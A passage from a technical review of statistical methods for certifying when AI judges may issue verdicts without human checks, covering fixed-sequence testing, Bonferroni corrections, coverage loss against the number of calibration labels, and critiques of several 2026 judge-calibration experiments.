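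P(R(λ̂) > α) ≤ P(λ* passes) ≤ δ.

So their theorem is correct for a list of thresholds fixed in advance. Their description is easy to misread because the instruction is to stop "at the last time" the limit is below α, while their formula also requires every stricter threshold to pass. A developer who works upward from the loosest threshold and stops at the first pass is running an uncorrected search.

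When Jung and colleagues use several judges in turn, they give each judge its own test sequence and an equal share of δ. With three judges and α = δ = 0.1, the minimum for each judge rises from 22 accepted labels to 33. The second judge is calibrated on the items the first judge declined, and some of those items' labels helped determine the first judge's threshold. This dependence probably makes the second test stricter, because the items just below the first threshold are the ones that made the first judge fail, but the proof doesn't address it.

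The thresholds can be tested in any order, as long as that order is chosen without using the calibration labels. Trying two orders and keeping the better result breaks this rule. *Risk-Controlled KV-Cache Eviction* (2026), which uses the method to decide how much of its working memory a language model can discard, notes that choosing between orders by their calibration results requires a further correction or fresh data.

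### Does the disagreement rate have to rise steadily?

Jung and colleagues introduce the method by saying that the disagreement rate is "near-monotonic", meaning it tends to rise as the threshold falls. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) treats this as an assumption of the guarantee, and as a weakness because real confidence scores can violate it.

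There are good reasons to think the guarantee requires agreement to rise steadily with confidence. Jung and colleagues say that near-monotonicity allows them to use fixed-sequence testing. Their proof also extends one by Bates and colleagues for a setting in which, as Angelopoulos and colleagues point out, the risk had to be monotonic. With GPT-4 as the judge, however, Jin and colleagues found that agreement did not always rise with confidence, whether the score came from the model's own probabilities or from simulated annotators. They saw the same on chat comparisons judged by Llama3-8B. These results would undermine the guarantee if it depended on a steady rise, so Jin and colleagues train a new confidence score that ranks verdicts better.

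But the proof above doesn't assume that the disagreement rate rises steadily from one threshold to the next. Suppose the true rates at three successive thresholds are 5%, 12% and 6%, and α is 10%. The second threshold is λ*, so the chance of a false certificate is still at most δ. The developer will usually settle on the first threshold and never test the third, even though its rate is below α. An uneven disagreement rate therefore reduces coverage but doesn't make the certificate less reliable.

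Kotte makes the same point. *When to Forget* (2026), which certifies rules for removing old material from an AI agent's context, also states that its guarantee doesn't require the risk to be monotonic. Basu does base the method on monotonicity, but limits a different risk, the share of all requests that a classifier accepts and gets wrong. That share is monotonic by definition, because it never falls as the classifier accepts more. The disagreement rate among accepted items isn't monotonic, because accepting more good verdicts lowers it.

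Jin and colleagues also report success rates that look like evidence against the proof. They calibrated a cascade of three judges on 500 labels with an 85% agreement target and δ = 0.1, and repeated this over 1,000 random splits. With simulated annotators, agreement on the test items met the target in 90.8% of splits on the AlpacaEval dataset but in only 46.9% on HH-RLHF. With the models' own probabilities, agreement never met the target on HH-RLHF, although average coverage was 58.6%.

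Random variation in the test set explains some misses. A threshold that barely passes at 90% confidence should miss the target on an equally large set of accepted test items about 18% of the time. That is far too little to explain these results, and uneven confidence can't explain the rest if the splits are random and the procedure follows the proof. The success rates may include only splits that produced a certificate, which could explain the extra misses because δ doesn't limit the share of issued certificates that are false. Or the experiments may have used a different procedure from the one in the proof.

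### The first threshold needs enough labels

With α = δ = 0.1, a threshold fails its test if fewer than 22 labelled pairs score at or above it, even if people agree with the judge on all of them. Jung and colleagues suggest starting from a threshold such as 0.999. If only 10 of 500 labelled pairs score that high, the first test fails, testing stops, and the judge abstains on everything, however good it is.

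Having just enough labels isn't much better. The table gives the probability that the first threshold passes.

| Accepted labels | Disagreements allowed | True rate 1% | True rate 3% | True rate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | cannot pass | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 22 | 0 | 80% | 51% | 32% |
| 37 | 0 | 69% | 32% | 15% |
| 38 | 1 | 94% | 68% | 43% |
| 52 | 2 | 98% | 80% | 51% |
| 65 | 3 | over 99% | 87% | 59% |

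If the first test uses 22 accepted labels, a judge with a true error rate of 3% fails it about half the time, even though that rate is less than a third of what the developer tolerates. With 37 labels, the judge fails two thirds of the time, because power follows a sawtooth, falling as labels are added until the test allows one more error. The judge needs 52 labels for an 80% chance of passing.

Published procedures handle this by skipping thresholds that accept too few items. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* skips those that could not pass even with no errors. In an experiment on photographs, with α = 0.15 and δ = 0.1, Angelopoulos and colleagues skip thresholds with fewer than 25 accepted items. This is a good choice because, at those settings, a threshold needs at least 25 accepted items to pass with one error.

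Kotte's rule is less suitable because it starts at the strictest threshold with at least 20 accepted items, whatever the target and the bound. At a 10% target, the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound needs 22 items without an error, and Kotte's version of simple Hoeffding needs 150. At a 5% target, the two bounds need 45 and 600. So a sequence that starts with 20 items stops immediately in all four cases. This may be why the certificates in Kotte's comparison covered more than 90% of items on average. Most of them probably came from cases where even the strictest threshold accepted a large share of the items.

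### Stopping at a chance cluster of disagreements

A good threshold can also fail because a few disagreements happen to fall among the highest-scoring pairs. Each extra threshold on the list adds another chance of this. Suppose a judge's true disagreement rate is 3% at every threshold, and the developer wants to certify the one that accepts 65 labels.

| Thresholds tested, by accepted labels | Chance of certifying the last one |
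|---|---|
| 65 only | 87% |
| 52, 65 | 78% |
| 22, 38, 52, 65 | 45% |
| Every number from 22 to 65 | 30% |

The last row does worst because its list includes the sizes just before each rise in the limit on disagreements. To pass at those sizes, the judge can have no disagreements in 37 labels, at most one in 51 and at most two in 64. The third row's list includes only the sizes where the limit rises.

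So a fine grid has a drawback here too, because it makes the lower thresholds harder to reach, even though each threshold keeps the full δ. Collecting more labels doesn't solve this if the list always starts at the threshold with 22 accepted labels, because the first tests are just as small, although their pairs are more confident.

### Thresholds taken from the calibration data

To test at exactly 22, 38 and 52 accepted labels, the developer has to set the thresholds using the calibration pairs' own scores. The proof assumes thresholds fixed in advance, so thresholds set this way need a separate argument.

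The test is valid only on average over the scores a calibration set might contain. Kotte argues that it also applies once all the calibration scores are known, because the candidate thresholds are then fixed. But the number of disagreements then no longer follows Bin(m, R(λ)), because each pair's chance of a disagreement depends on its own score. Suppose half the pairs above a threshold have a 5% disagreement rate and the other half, with lower scores, have 17%. The overall rate is 11%, so the threshold is bad. If all 22 accepted labels happen to come from the first half, the threshold still passes 32% of the time.

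Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) give a better argument in *Unanimously Wrong*, about a system that answers medical questions and abstains when unsure. They argue that, given only the threshold's value and which calibration items score above it, those items are still independent draws from the population above the threshold, so the binomial test is valid. The test leaves out the item whose score sets the threshold, because that item was selected by its rank and not drawn at random. To get exactly 22 accepted labels, the developer sets the threshold at the 23rd-highest score and accepts only pairs that score strictly higher.

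This proves that each test is valid separately, which is enough for a Bonferroni correction. Fixed-sequence testing requires more than separate validity, because the scores also determine which threshold on the list is the first bad one.

The proof can be completed if the true disagreement rate rises steadily as the threshold falls. Let λ₀ be the score at which the rate reaches α. The first bad threshold on the list then depends only on how many calibration pairs score above λ₀, and that count is independent of their labels. People disagree with the pairs above λ₀ at rate α, and with any accepted pairs below it at a higher average rate, so this threshold passes with probability at most δ. The argument fails without a steady rise, so monotonicity matters for the guarantee when the thresholds come from the calibration scores. The same problem affects rules that skip thresholds with too few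 accepted labels, because the calibration scores determine where the sequence starts.

A developer can avoid the problem by using the unlabelled pool to set the thresholds before drawing any pairs to label, for example so that they accept 20%, 30% and 40% of the pool. The original proof then applies.

### Ways to avoid an early stop, and what they cost

The developer can also use the unlabelled scores to choose where to start. With 250 labels, a threshold that accepts 25% of the pool will have about 62 accepted labels on average, and at least 52 about 95% of the time. Choosing the starting threshold this way uses no labels, but the developer can't then certify a stricter one. If the judge is reliable only on its most confident 10% of pairs, the first test will probably fail.

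A coarser grid also requires no extra labels and gives the procedure fewer chances to stop early, but it can miss the best threshold, as it can with Bonferroni.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also suggest using several starting points when the developer doesn't know which thresholds are most likely to pass. The developer divides δ by the number of starts and runs a separate sequence from each one, so a failure in one sequence doesn't end the others. The minimum number of accepted labels rises from 22 to 29 with two starts, and to 51 with the 20 starts they give as an example. For an 80% chance of certifying a starting threshold with a true disagreement rate of 5%, the developer needs 179 accepted labels with two starts and 287 with ten.

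Another option is to continue testing after a failure. *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Fixed Sequence Multiple Testing* (2016) studies procedures that stop only after a set number of tests have failed, and credits the idea to Hommel and Kropf (2005). The earlier proof needs only a small change to cover a procedure that stops at the second failure. This procedure can issue a false certificate only if the first or second bad threshold on the list passes. Testing every threshold at δ/2 therefore keeps the total risk within δ, and the minimum is again 29 labels.

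Wiens introduced the fallback procedure in 2003. Unlike fixed-sequence testing, it gives every threshold a share of the error budget δ at the start, according to *Graphical approaches for the control of generalised error rates* (2020). If a threshold passes, its share is added to the next one's. If it fails, its share is lost, but the next threshold can still be tested with its own share.

The developer can also concentrate the shares of δ on a few thresholds. For example, half could go to the threshold with 20% coverage and half to the one with 40%. The threshold at 40% is then tested with the full δ if the thresholds at 20% and 30% both pass, and with half of δ otherwise. This method is never worse than running two separate sequences starting at those thresholds. If every threshold starts with an equal share, the method is never worse than a Bonferroni correction.

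The table compares these methods for the judge described at the start of the section. The last column gives the total number of labels needed for an 80% chance of certifying the threshold with 40% coverage.

| Method | Fewest accepted labels that can pass | Total labels |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold fixed in advance | 22 | 320 |
| Fixed sequence from 20% coverage | 22 | about 390 |
| Starts at 20% and 40%, half of δ each | 29 | 448 |
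| Fallback with the same two shares | 29 | at most 448 |
| Fixed sequence from 10% coverage | 22 | 520 |
| Bonferroni correction, ten thresholds | 44 | 718 |

These totals assume that each threshold accepts its average number of labels. For the fixed sequence starting at 10% coverage, the first test determines the total. With 519 labels, the first threshold would have fewer than 52 accepted labels and could pass with at most one disagreement. The fixed-sequence figures also depend on stricter thresholds having lower disagreement rates, unlike the Bonferroni figure, because under Bonferroni each threshold passes or fails regardless of the order.

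### Fixed-sequence testing and Bonferroni on the same labels

Suppose the developer has 250 labelled pairs and ten thresholds, which accept 25, 50, 75 pairs and so on. The table shows how many disagreements each method allows at the first five thresholds and how many occur in two possible samples. At the other five thresholds, both samples have too many disagreements for either method.

| Accepted labels | Allowed, fixed sequence | Allowed, Bonferroni | Sample A | Sample B |
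|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | cannot pass | 0 | 1 |
| 50 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 75 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 125 | 7 | 4 | 8 | 8 |

In sample A, fixed-sequence testing passes the first four thresholds and certifies 40% coverage, while Bonferroni certifies nothing. In sample B, one of the 25 most confident verdicts is a disagreement, so fixed-sequence testing stops at the first threshold and the judge abstains on everything. This happens although sample B has fewer disagreements than sample A among its top 100 pairs, and Bonferroni certifies 40% coverage on it.

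Starting the sequence at 50 accepted labels would have certified 40% coverage in both samples. Bonferroni can still certify more coverage than a sequence that starts there. If the top 50 pairs contained 2 disagreements and the top 100 contained 3, the sequence would fail its first test and stop, while Bonferroni would certify the threshold at 100.

Sample A is the more typical case for a judge whose true disagreement rates are 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% at the first four thresholds:

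| Method, with 250 labels | Certifies at least one of the four | Certifies 40% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence from 10% coverage | 60% | 34% |
| Fixed sequence from 20% coverage | 55% | 41% |
| Starts at 20% and 40%, half of δ each | 65% | 44% |
| Fallback with the same two shares | 65% | 48% |
| Bonferroni correction | 38% | 26% |

With this few labels, the fallback procedure does better than either fixed sequence because it allows another test if the first one fails. Testing only the threshold at 40% would succeed 62% of the time, but the developer would have to know in advance that it was the right one to test.

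The advantage of fixed-sequence testing over Bonferroni grows as the grid gets finer. For 100 thresholds and δ = 0.1, Basu calculates that fixed-sequence testing cuts the margin required by simple Hoeffding by a factor of 1.73. This reduces the number of labels needed at each threshold by a factor of 1.73², or three.

On real data, fixed-sequence testing shows a smaller benefit when labels are either very scarce or plentiful. *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026) tested rules for deciding which of a language model's answers to keep. In 300 trials at its main target, Bonferroni certified no rule, while fixed-sequence testing certified one in 23 and 22 trials with the two best orders, which were fitted on separate problems. Angelopoulos and colleagues had 4,000 calibration images for a model that lists the objects in a photograph. With a loose target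 of 50% false labels, the median list had six objects under fixed-sequence testing and five under Bonferroni, with almost no difference for longer lists.

Wang, Wang and Yang chose Bonferroni because one wrong answer among the highest-scoring questions would stop fixed-sequence testing before any threshold passed. The list of thresholds they considered starts at 5% coverage. On their main dataset, the system's eight sampled answers agreed from the start on 746 questions, and half of those went into the calibration set, so the first threshold would accept about 18 questions. At a tolerated error rate of 15%, with δ = 0.05 split between two groups of questions, a threshold must accept at least 23 questions to pass, even with no errors. A fixed sequence that started at 5% coverage would therefore always fail at its first test. Starting at 10% coverage would give the first test about 37 questions,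 enough to pass with one error.

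## How much coverage is lost when the calibration set is small?

With few labels, a developer can often certify only a strict threshold, so the judge abstains more than it needs to. In the example below, a developer who knew every disagreement rate would let the judge accept 67% of pairs. The developer can certify about 63% coverage with 10,000 labels, 57% with 2,000, and 45% with 500, but usually can't certify any threshold with 100. The loss is larger when disagreement rises slowly with coverage, and searching over many thresholds increases it further.

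### From the margin to the coverage loss

Let R(c) be the disagreement rate when the judge accepts the share c of pairs on which it is most confident. A developer who knew R(c) would choose c*, the largest coverage c for which R(c) ≤ α. The coverage loss is c* minus the coverage the developer can certify.

At coverage c, about nc of the n labels fall on accepted pairs. If the observed disagreement rate equals the true one, the normal approximation says that the threshold passes when R(c) is below α by at least

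z_δ √(α(1 − α) / (nc)).

This is the statistical margin. The developer creates it by lowering coverage. If s is the slope of R(c), then lowering coverage by x lowers the disagreement rate by about s times x. Setting this equal to the margin gives

c* − c ≈ z_δ √(α(1 − α) / (nc)) / s.

The lost coverage shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of human labels, so halving the loss takes roughly four times as many labels. *Promises and Pitfalls of Threshold-based Auto-labeling* (2022) gives the same rate for systems that automatically label data above a confidence threshold. Keeping the excess error to around ε takes a number of human labels proportional to 1/ε², which is the best possible up to logarithmic factors.

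### A worked curve

Suppose the disagreement rate at coverage c is R(c) = 0.05 + 0.15c. With α = 0.15, coverage could reach 0.10/0.15, or 67%, if R were known exactly. With δ = 0.1, the margin in the formula's numerator is 1.28 × 0.357 / √(nc), or 0.458/√(nc). For n = 10,000 labels, the margin at 67% coverage is 0.0056. Dividing it by the slope of R, 0.15, gives a coverage loss of 3.7 points.

For small calibration sets this shortcut is too optimistic. Lowering coverage also leaves fewer accepted labels, which widens the margin and forces coverage down again. The developer has to solve

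0.10 − 0.15c = 0.458 / √(nc).

With 500 labels, the shortcut gives 50% coverage and the equation gives 47%. With 100 labels, the shortcut gives 29%. The equation has no solution when there are fewer than 212 labels.

The exact bound replaces the equation with the condition BetaInv(0.9; mR + 1, m − mR) ≤ 0.15, where m = nc. The table compares the results. The third column assumes an average sample, and a threshold at that coverage has only about a 50% chance of passing. The fourth column therefore gives the highest coverage at which a threshold has an 80% chance of passing. The last column also assumes an average sample but divides δ among 100 thresholds.

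| Labels | Normal approximation | Exact bound | Exact bound, 80% chance | Exact bound, Bonferroni over 100 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 63% | 63% | 60% | 57% |
| 2,000 | 58% | 57% | 51% | 42% |
| 500 | 47% | 45% | none | none |
| 100 | none | none | none | none |

The exact bound certifies slightly less coverage than the approximation, but it raises the smallest workable calibration set from 212 labels to about 265. At that size, the developer can certify only about 24% coverage.

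The coverage lost depends on how steeply disagreement rises with coverage, as well as on the number of labels. Suppose disagreement started at 8.3% and rose by 10 points instead of 15. Knowing the true curve would still allow 67% coverage, but 2,000 labels would certify 52% instead of 57%, and 500 labels would certify nothing in an average sample. A confidence score that barely separates good verdicts from bad ones produces a flat curve like this, so the developer has to give up a lot of coverage for each point of margin.

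Whether more labels are worth collecting depends on how many pairs the judge will evaluate. Going from 500 labels to 2,000 raises coverage by about 12 percentage points, which lets the judge settle about 120,000 more pairs in a pool of a million but only about 1,200 more in a pool of 10,000. If people would otherwise label every pair the judge declines, a developer with the smaller pool would do better to stop at 500, because the 1,500 extra labels would save only about 1,200.

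### Small calibration sets give all or nothing

Certification is sometimes possible even where the table shows "None". With 100 labels, a threshold that accepts 34 of them can pass with up to 2 disagreements, which happens 32% of the time in the worked example. About a third of developers would therefore certify 34% coverage and the rest would certify none, for an average of about 11%.

In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) plan certificates by multiplying the share of items a threshold accepts by its exact chance of passing. They note that calculating this chance from the average number of accepted labels can be misleading, because the chance doesn't change in proportion to that number. In one small example, the shortcut gives an expected coverage of 50%, while the full calculation gives 28%.

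Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, measured how often small calibration sets produce a certificate. Seven language models attempted school mathematics problems, and several confidence scores predicted which solutions were correct. Each calibration set had between 67 and 158 problems. The tolerated error rate was three quarters of the model's overall error rate, with δ = 0.1 and a Bonferroni correction over up to 20 thresholds. For 15 of the 21 combinations of model and score in the main comparison, the procedure issued a certificate in at most 10% of random draws, and average coverage was 5%.

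When fixed-sequence testing started at a threshold with enough accepted labels, average coverage rose to 16% and 28% of draws produced a certificate. Those certificates covered almost 60% of solutions on average. The other 72% of draws had no coverage, so a developer who read only the 16% average would wrongly expect a little coverage every time.

Rare certificates are also less trustworthy than they look. The guarantee caps the probability of issuing a false certificate at δ, so if a procedure issues certificates with probability P, the chance that an issued certificate is false can be as high as δ/P. In one of Balaji's simulations, with 78 labels and a strict target, the Bonferroni procedure issued a certificate in 0.4% of draws, and 69% of those certificates were false. The guarantee still held easily, because only about 0.3% of all draws produced a false certificate and almost all the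 rest ended in abstention. Most of the false certificates missed the target by little, and their median true error rate was about 11% above it in relative terms.

In the simulations, coverage also depends heavily on how well the confidence score ranks correct solutions above incorrect ones. Balaji considered an overall error rate of 16% and a target of 12%. When the score ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one 76% of the time, fixed-sequence testing issued a certificate in most draws with about 200 problems or more, and covered half the solutions with about 500. When the score ranked them correctly only 66% of the time, the procedure certified fewer than half the solutions even with 3,000 problems.

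### Coverage by calibration size for a judge that can search the web

Badshah and colleagues provide the most direct measurements for AI judges. Their judge reads a question and another model's answer, and classifies the answer as correct or incorrect, at first without search results. Its uncertainty score comes from the probabilities it assigns to "True" and "False". If the score is above one threshold, the system searches the web and reruns the judge with the top three results. If the new score is above a second threshold, the judge abstains.

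The experiments used 2,000 items from each of four question-answering datasets, two models to answer the questions and four small judges, giving 32 configurations. For each, the researchers randomly split the items into calibration and test halves 100 times and applied the exact binomial bound with δ = 0.05. They then varied the size of the calibration set, using Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, both to answer the questions and to judge the answers. The table shows average coverage on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and on the easier TriviaQA.

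| Calibration items | HotpotQA, α = 0.15 | HotpotQA, α = 0.2 | TriviaQA, α = 0.1 | TriviaQA, α = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 25% | 55% | 38% | 81% |
| 500 | 41% | 70% | 54% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 49% | 74% | 63% | 91% |
| 1,500 | 53% | 77% | 66% | 92% |

The first HotpotQA column fits the square-root rule well because its four coverage figures fall almost on a straight line when plotted against 1/√n. Extending that line to infinite n gives coverage of about 69%. If that extrapolation is right, the judge lost about 44 percentage points of coverage with 200 labels, 20 with 1,000 and 16 with 1,500. More labels made little difference on TriviaQA at α = 0.15 because the judge was wrong on only about 16% of items, so nearly all of them qualified.

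More labels also made little difference at targets that were too strict for the judge. On HotpotQA at α = 0.1, coverage was 3% with 200 calibration items and 4% with 1,500. At α = 0.05, coverage was zero at every calibration set size.

Raising the confidence level by lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.01 increases z_δ from 1.645 to 2.326. The square of that ratio is 2.0, so by the formula the stricter level should reduce coverage as much as halving the number of labels. With 1,000 items at δ = 0.01, coverage on HotpotQA was 37% at α = 0.15 and 69% at α = 0.2, close to the 41% and 70% that 500 items gave at δ = 0.05. On TriviaQA, coverage under the two settings was within 2 percentage points at both α = 0.1 and α = 0.15.

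### What else changes coverage

Badshah and colleagues also varied most other parts of the system, and several of these changes affected coverage more than the number of labels did. The table gives coverage on HotpotQA at α = 0.15. Apart from the change named in each row, every run uses Qwen3-8B with search as the judge, 1,000 calibration items and δ = 0.05.

| Change | Coverage |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
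| 200 calibration items | 25% |
| 1,500 calibration items | 53% |
| Smaller judge (Qwen3-4B) | 9% |
| Larger judge (Qwen3-14B) | 64% |
| Different judge (Llama-3.1-8B) | 65% |
| Answers from a stronger model (Llama-3.1-70B) | 31% |
| Uncertainty score from a fine-tuned adapter | 76% |
| No second attempt | 1% |
| Second attempt with an empty space for search results | 32% |
| Fresh search results three months later | 49% |

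The adapter is a small add-on to the judge, trained to predict whether the judge's verdict is correct. It raised coverage from 4% to 44% on HotpotQA at α = 0.1, but lowered it from 12% to zero on TriviaQA at α = 0.05. A simpler classifier trained on the judge's internal states gave 47% coverage on HotpotQA at α = 0.15, slightly less than the original score gave. The researchers trained both on the calibration set itself, using cross-validation so that no item's score came from a model trained on that item. But the binomial proof applies only to scores fixed before anyone uses the calibration labels, so it doesn't cover these results.

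Web search helps less than the paper suggests. On HotpotQA at α = 0.2, the system reached 74% coverage, against at most 7% for versions without retrieved evidence, according to the paper's text. But the paper's table lists 57% for a version that used the search prompt without any search results, so most of the gain on this dataset came from asking again with a different prompt. A second attempt alone wasn't enough, since asking the judge to check its own first verdict reached only 7%. At α = 0.1, the search prompt reached 9% coverage without search results and 4% with them.

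More search results didn't help either. With answers from Llama-3.1-70B and α = 0.2, increasing the number of results from three to nine changed coverage by at most one percentage point on three datasets and lowered it from 48% to 36% on PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects. Search made the judge less certain on 14% to 29% of items, depending on the dataset.

The guarantee also assumes that search results stay comparable after calibration. When the researchers repeated the searches three months later, on average fewer than half of the pages were the same, but coverage changed by at most 6 points and average error stayed below the target.

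### Who decides whether the verdict was right

The reference labels for the calibration items in these experiments came from another language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, not from people. It compared each answer with the dataset's known solutions. The results therefore concern agreement with this model. Coverage under human labels could be higher or lower if the model makes mistakes or if people would apply a different standard.

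The labelling rule affected coverage much more than going from 200 calibration items to 1,500 did. With Qwen3-14B as the judge and α = 0.15, coverage on HotpotQA was 64% with labels from the model, but only 3% when an answer had to match a known solution exactly. On NQ-Open, a set of questions typed into Google, it fell from 56% to zero. Exact matching is stricter but not necessarily better, because it marks many correct answers as wrong when they are worded differently, and a judge that accepts them then appears to make more mistakes.

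### The cost of searching over pairs of thresholds

The thresholds behind the coverage figures above are also uncertified, because the figures come from the uncorrected search over every pair. *Symmetry-Aware Likelihood-Orbit Aggregation for Selective Left-Right Claim Verification* (2026) also searches without a correction, and explicitly disclaims any finite-sample guarantee for the result.

The table shows how Qwen3-8B's coverage changed when Badshah and colleagues applied a Bonferroni correction for all the pairs, which can number a million.

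| Dataset | Target | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | α = 0.2 | 74% | 30% |
| HotpotQA | α = 0.15 | 49% | 0% |
| NQ-Open | α = 0.2 | 82% | 5% |
| TriviaQA | α = 0.2 | 100% | 93% |
| TriviaQA | α = 0.1 | 63% | 1% |
| PopQA | α = 0.1 | 87% | 0% |

At α = 0.1, the correction removed almost all coverage on both TriviaQA and PopQA. The paper's claim that it removes very little coverage on these datasets is true only at loose targets.

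Coverage drops this much because the correction divides 0.05 by a million, which raises z_δ in the coverage formula from 1.645 to 5.33. The square of the ratio is about 10.5, so the correction reduces coverage as much as cutting the calibration set from 1,000 items to about 95 would. With 800 accepted items and α = 0.2, the uncorrected test passes at an observed error rate of up to 17.6%, while the corrected test passes only up to 12.8%.

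Badshah and colleagues argue that this correction is far too strict, because the accepted sets overlap so much that a million pairs give far fewer than a million separate chances of a false certificate. They conclude that the coverage a valid method could reach lies between the two columns, much closer to the uncorrected one.

The first half of this argument is convincing. In Balaji's simulations, a Bonferroni correction over 20 thresholds produced a false certificate in at most 0.3% of draws, although δ allowed 10%. But this doesn't show how close a valid method could get to the uncorrected figures, and Badshah and colleagues don't test a method that uses the overlap.

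A developer could avoid much of the loss by fixing a coarser grid of thresholds in advance. Ten thresholds for each of the two attempts make 100 pairs, and dividing δ by 100 has about the same effect as cutting the calibration set to a quarter of its size, or 250 items. On HotpotQA at α = 0.2, uncorrected coverage was 55% with 200 items and 70% with 500. Coverage with a valid certificate might therefore be about 55% to 60%, compared with 30% when correcting for every pair, unless the coarse grid misses the best thresholds.

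Using some of the labels to choose the threshold and the rest to test it would also avoid the Bonferroni correction. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) offers this split as an alternative for a system that checks mathematical answers with formal proofs.

### An average error below the target is weak evidence

Badshah and colleagues defend the uncorrected search because the average test error rate never exceeded α. But many calibrations can fail even when the average is low. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026), whose method has no finite-sample guarantee, recommends counting how many repeated splits exceed the target.

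On TriviaQA with Qwen3-14B as the judge and α = 0.1, the average error rate was 9%, and results reportedly varied by 1 to 2 points between splits, typically. If the variation was roughly bell-shaped, between a sixth and a third of the splits exceeded 10% on the test items, compared with about 12% for a threshold that only just passes a valid test. The uncorrected search may therefore exceed 10% too often, but the published figures are rounded too coarsely to tell.

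Splits in which the judge accepts nothing can also pull down the average error rate. On PopQA with the smallest judge and α = 0.1, the average error rate and average coverage were both 1%. At α = 0.15, the same judge covered 91% of items with an average error rate of 13%. The error rate at α = 0.1 was probably so low because the judge accepted nothing in most splits and the researchers counted the error rate in those splits as zero.

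Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested 100 thresholds for models that answer questions about medical images, with a Bonferroni correction for searching over them, a tolerated error rate of 20% and δ = 0.05. On one benchmark, the certified coverage of Qwen3-VL-8B, averaged over five draws of the labels, rose from zero with 100 labels to 29.5% with 250, 48.7% with 500 and 54.1% with 1,000. The averages include draws that certified nothing, which happened at least once with 250 labels. A weaker model, LLaVA-NeXT-13B, got no certificate at any of these sizes.

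Across all the models, datasets and calibration sizes the researchers tested, 1 of 210 certified thresholds had an error rate above the 20% limit on the test questions. When they instead chose the loosest threshold whose observed error rate was within the limit, 409 of 778 had a test error rate above it. The failure rate for certified thresholds is well below 5%, which fits the argument that Bonferroni is stricter than necessary. However, the draws overlap, and the Bentkus bound they used is itself stricter than the exact one.

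## What did judges calibrated on about 500 human labels achieve?

With 500 human labels, Jung and colleagues' cascade of three AI judges covered 55.7% of comparisons between summaries at a 90% agreement target, and met the target in 90.8% of runs. They report similar success on two sets of chat comparisons. But the average agreement in their results is much closer to the target than 500 labels should allow, so a developer who plans from these coverage figures will probably collect too few labels. Two 2026 replications with newer judges often missed their targets, and one contains figures that cannot all be correct.

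### The experiments

Jung and colleagues used three datasets. TL;DR contains pairs of summaries of online posts, ChatArena contains about 5,200 pairs of chatbot answers, and Auto-J is a smaller benchmark that also allows ties. The researchers calibrated on 500 items for TL;DR and ChatArena and 392 for Auto-J, set δ = 0.1, and repeated each experiment on 1,000 random splits into calibration and test items.

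The judges were Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo. Each pair went to Mistral-7B first. If its confidence score was below its threshold, the pair went to GPT-3.5, and then to GPT-4 if GPT-3.5's score was also below its threshold. If GPT-4's score was too low as well, the cascade abstained. All three models are now several generations old, so the results are better evidence about the method than about what a current judge could cover.

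The confidence score comes from simulated annotators. The researchers prompt the same judge five times, each time with five example comparisons and one annotator's choices on them, and average the probabilities the judge assigns to each answer. If the probabilities for answer A are 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, the verdict is A and the score is 0.74. ChatArena and Auto-J have only one annotation per pair, so the researchers vary the examples between prompts instead of the annotator. For Auto-J, they use three prompts with three examples each.

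This score was much closer to the true agreement rate than the judge's own probability was. On TL;DR, the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and actual agreement fell from 19.6 to 3.9 points. Much of the improvement didn't come from imitating real people, though, since the gap still fell to 7.9 points when the researchers gave the example comparisons random labels.

For a certified threshold, it matters more that the score ranks good verdicts above bad ones than that it is the right size overall, because the calibration labels correct a score that is uniformly too high. For GPT-4 on TL;DR, the chance that a verdict people agreed with scored higher than one they disagreed with rose only from 73.1% to 75.5%, and random labels gave 73.4%.

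The example comparisons are also human labels, so five annotators with five examples each add 25 judgments to the total. These examples should come from outside the calibration set.

### Coverage and success rates

| | TL;DR | ChatArena | Auto-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement target | 90% | 85% | 80% |
| Calibration labels | 500 | 500 | 392 |
| Coverage | 55.7% | 63.2% | 42.6% |
| Runs that met the target | 90.8% | 91.0% | 90.2% |
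| Verdicts from Mistral-7B | 28.3% | 23.7% | 49.3% |
| Verdicts from GPT-3.5 | 28.2% | 58.8% | 21.8% |
| Verdicts from GPT-4 | 43.5% | 17.5% | 28.9% |

On TL;DR, coverage fell from 77.9% at an 80% agreement target to 28.9% at a 95% target. On Auto-J, GPT-4 without abstention agreed with people on 63.2% of pairs, so the cascade had to decline more than half of them to meet an 80% target.

The cheaper models saved less money than you would expect from their share of the verdicts, because simulating five annotators takes five calls to each judge. On ChatArena at an 85% target, the full cascade cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every pair. With one simulated annotator, the ratio fell to 0.66, while coverage fell only from 63.2% to 60.9%.

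Setting GPT-4's threshold from the observed disagreement rate alone met the target in only about half the runs on each dataset, with coverage close to the cascade's. Trusting the score and setting λ to the agreement target met it in only 42.0% of runs on TL;DR, 2.4% on Auto-J and 0.1% on ChatArena.

With Mistral-7B, the observed-rate rule accepted fewer items than the certified rule did in the cascade: 0% versus 15.0% of all items on ChatArena, 5.6% versus 15.8% on TL;DR, and 12.1% versus 21.0% on Auto-J. It should always accept at least as many, because any threshold that passes the exact test also has an observed disagreement rate below α. The most likely explanation is that the observed-rate rule used a different confidence score, such as the judge's own probability. If so, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bound, because the score changed as well.

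### How the cascade divides the labels

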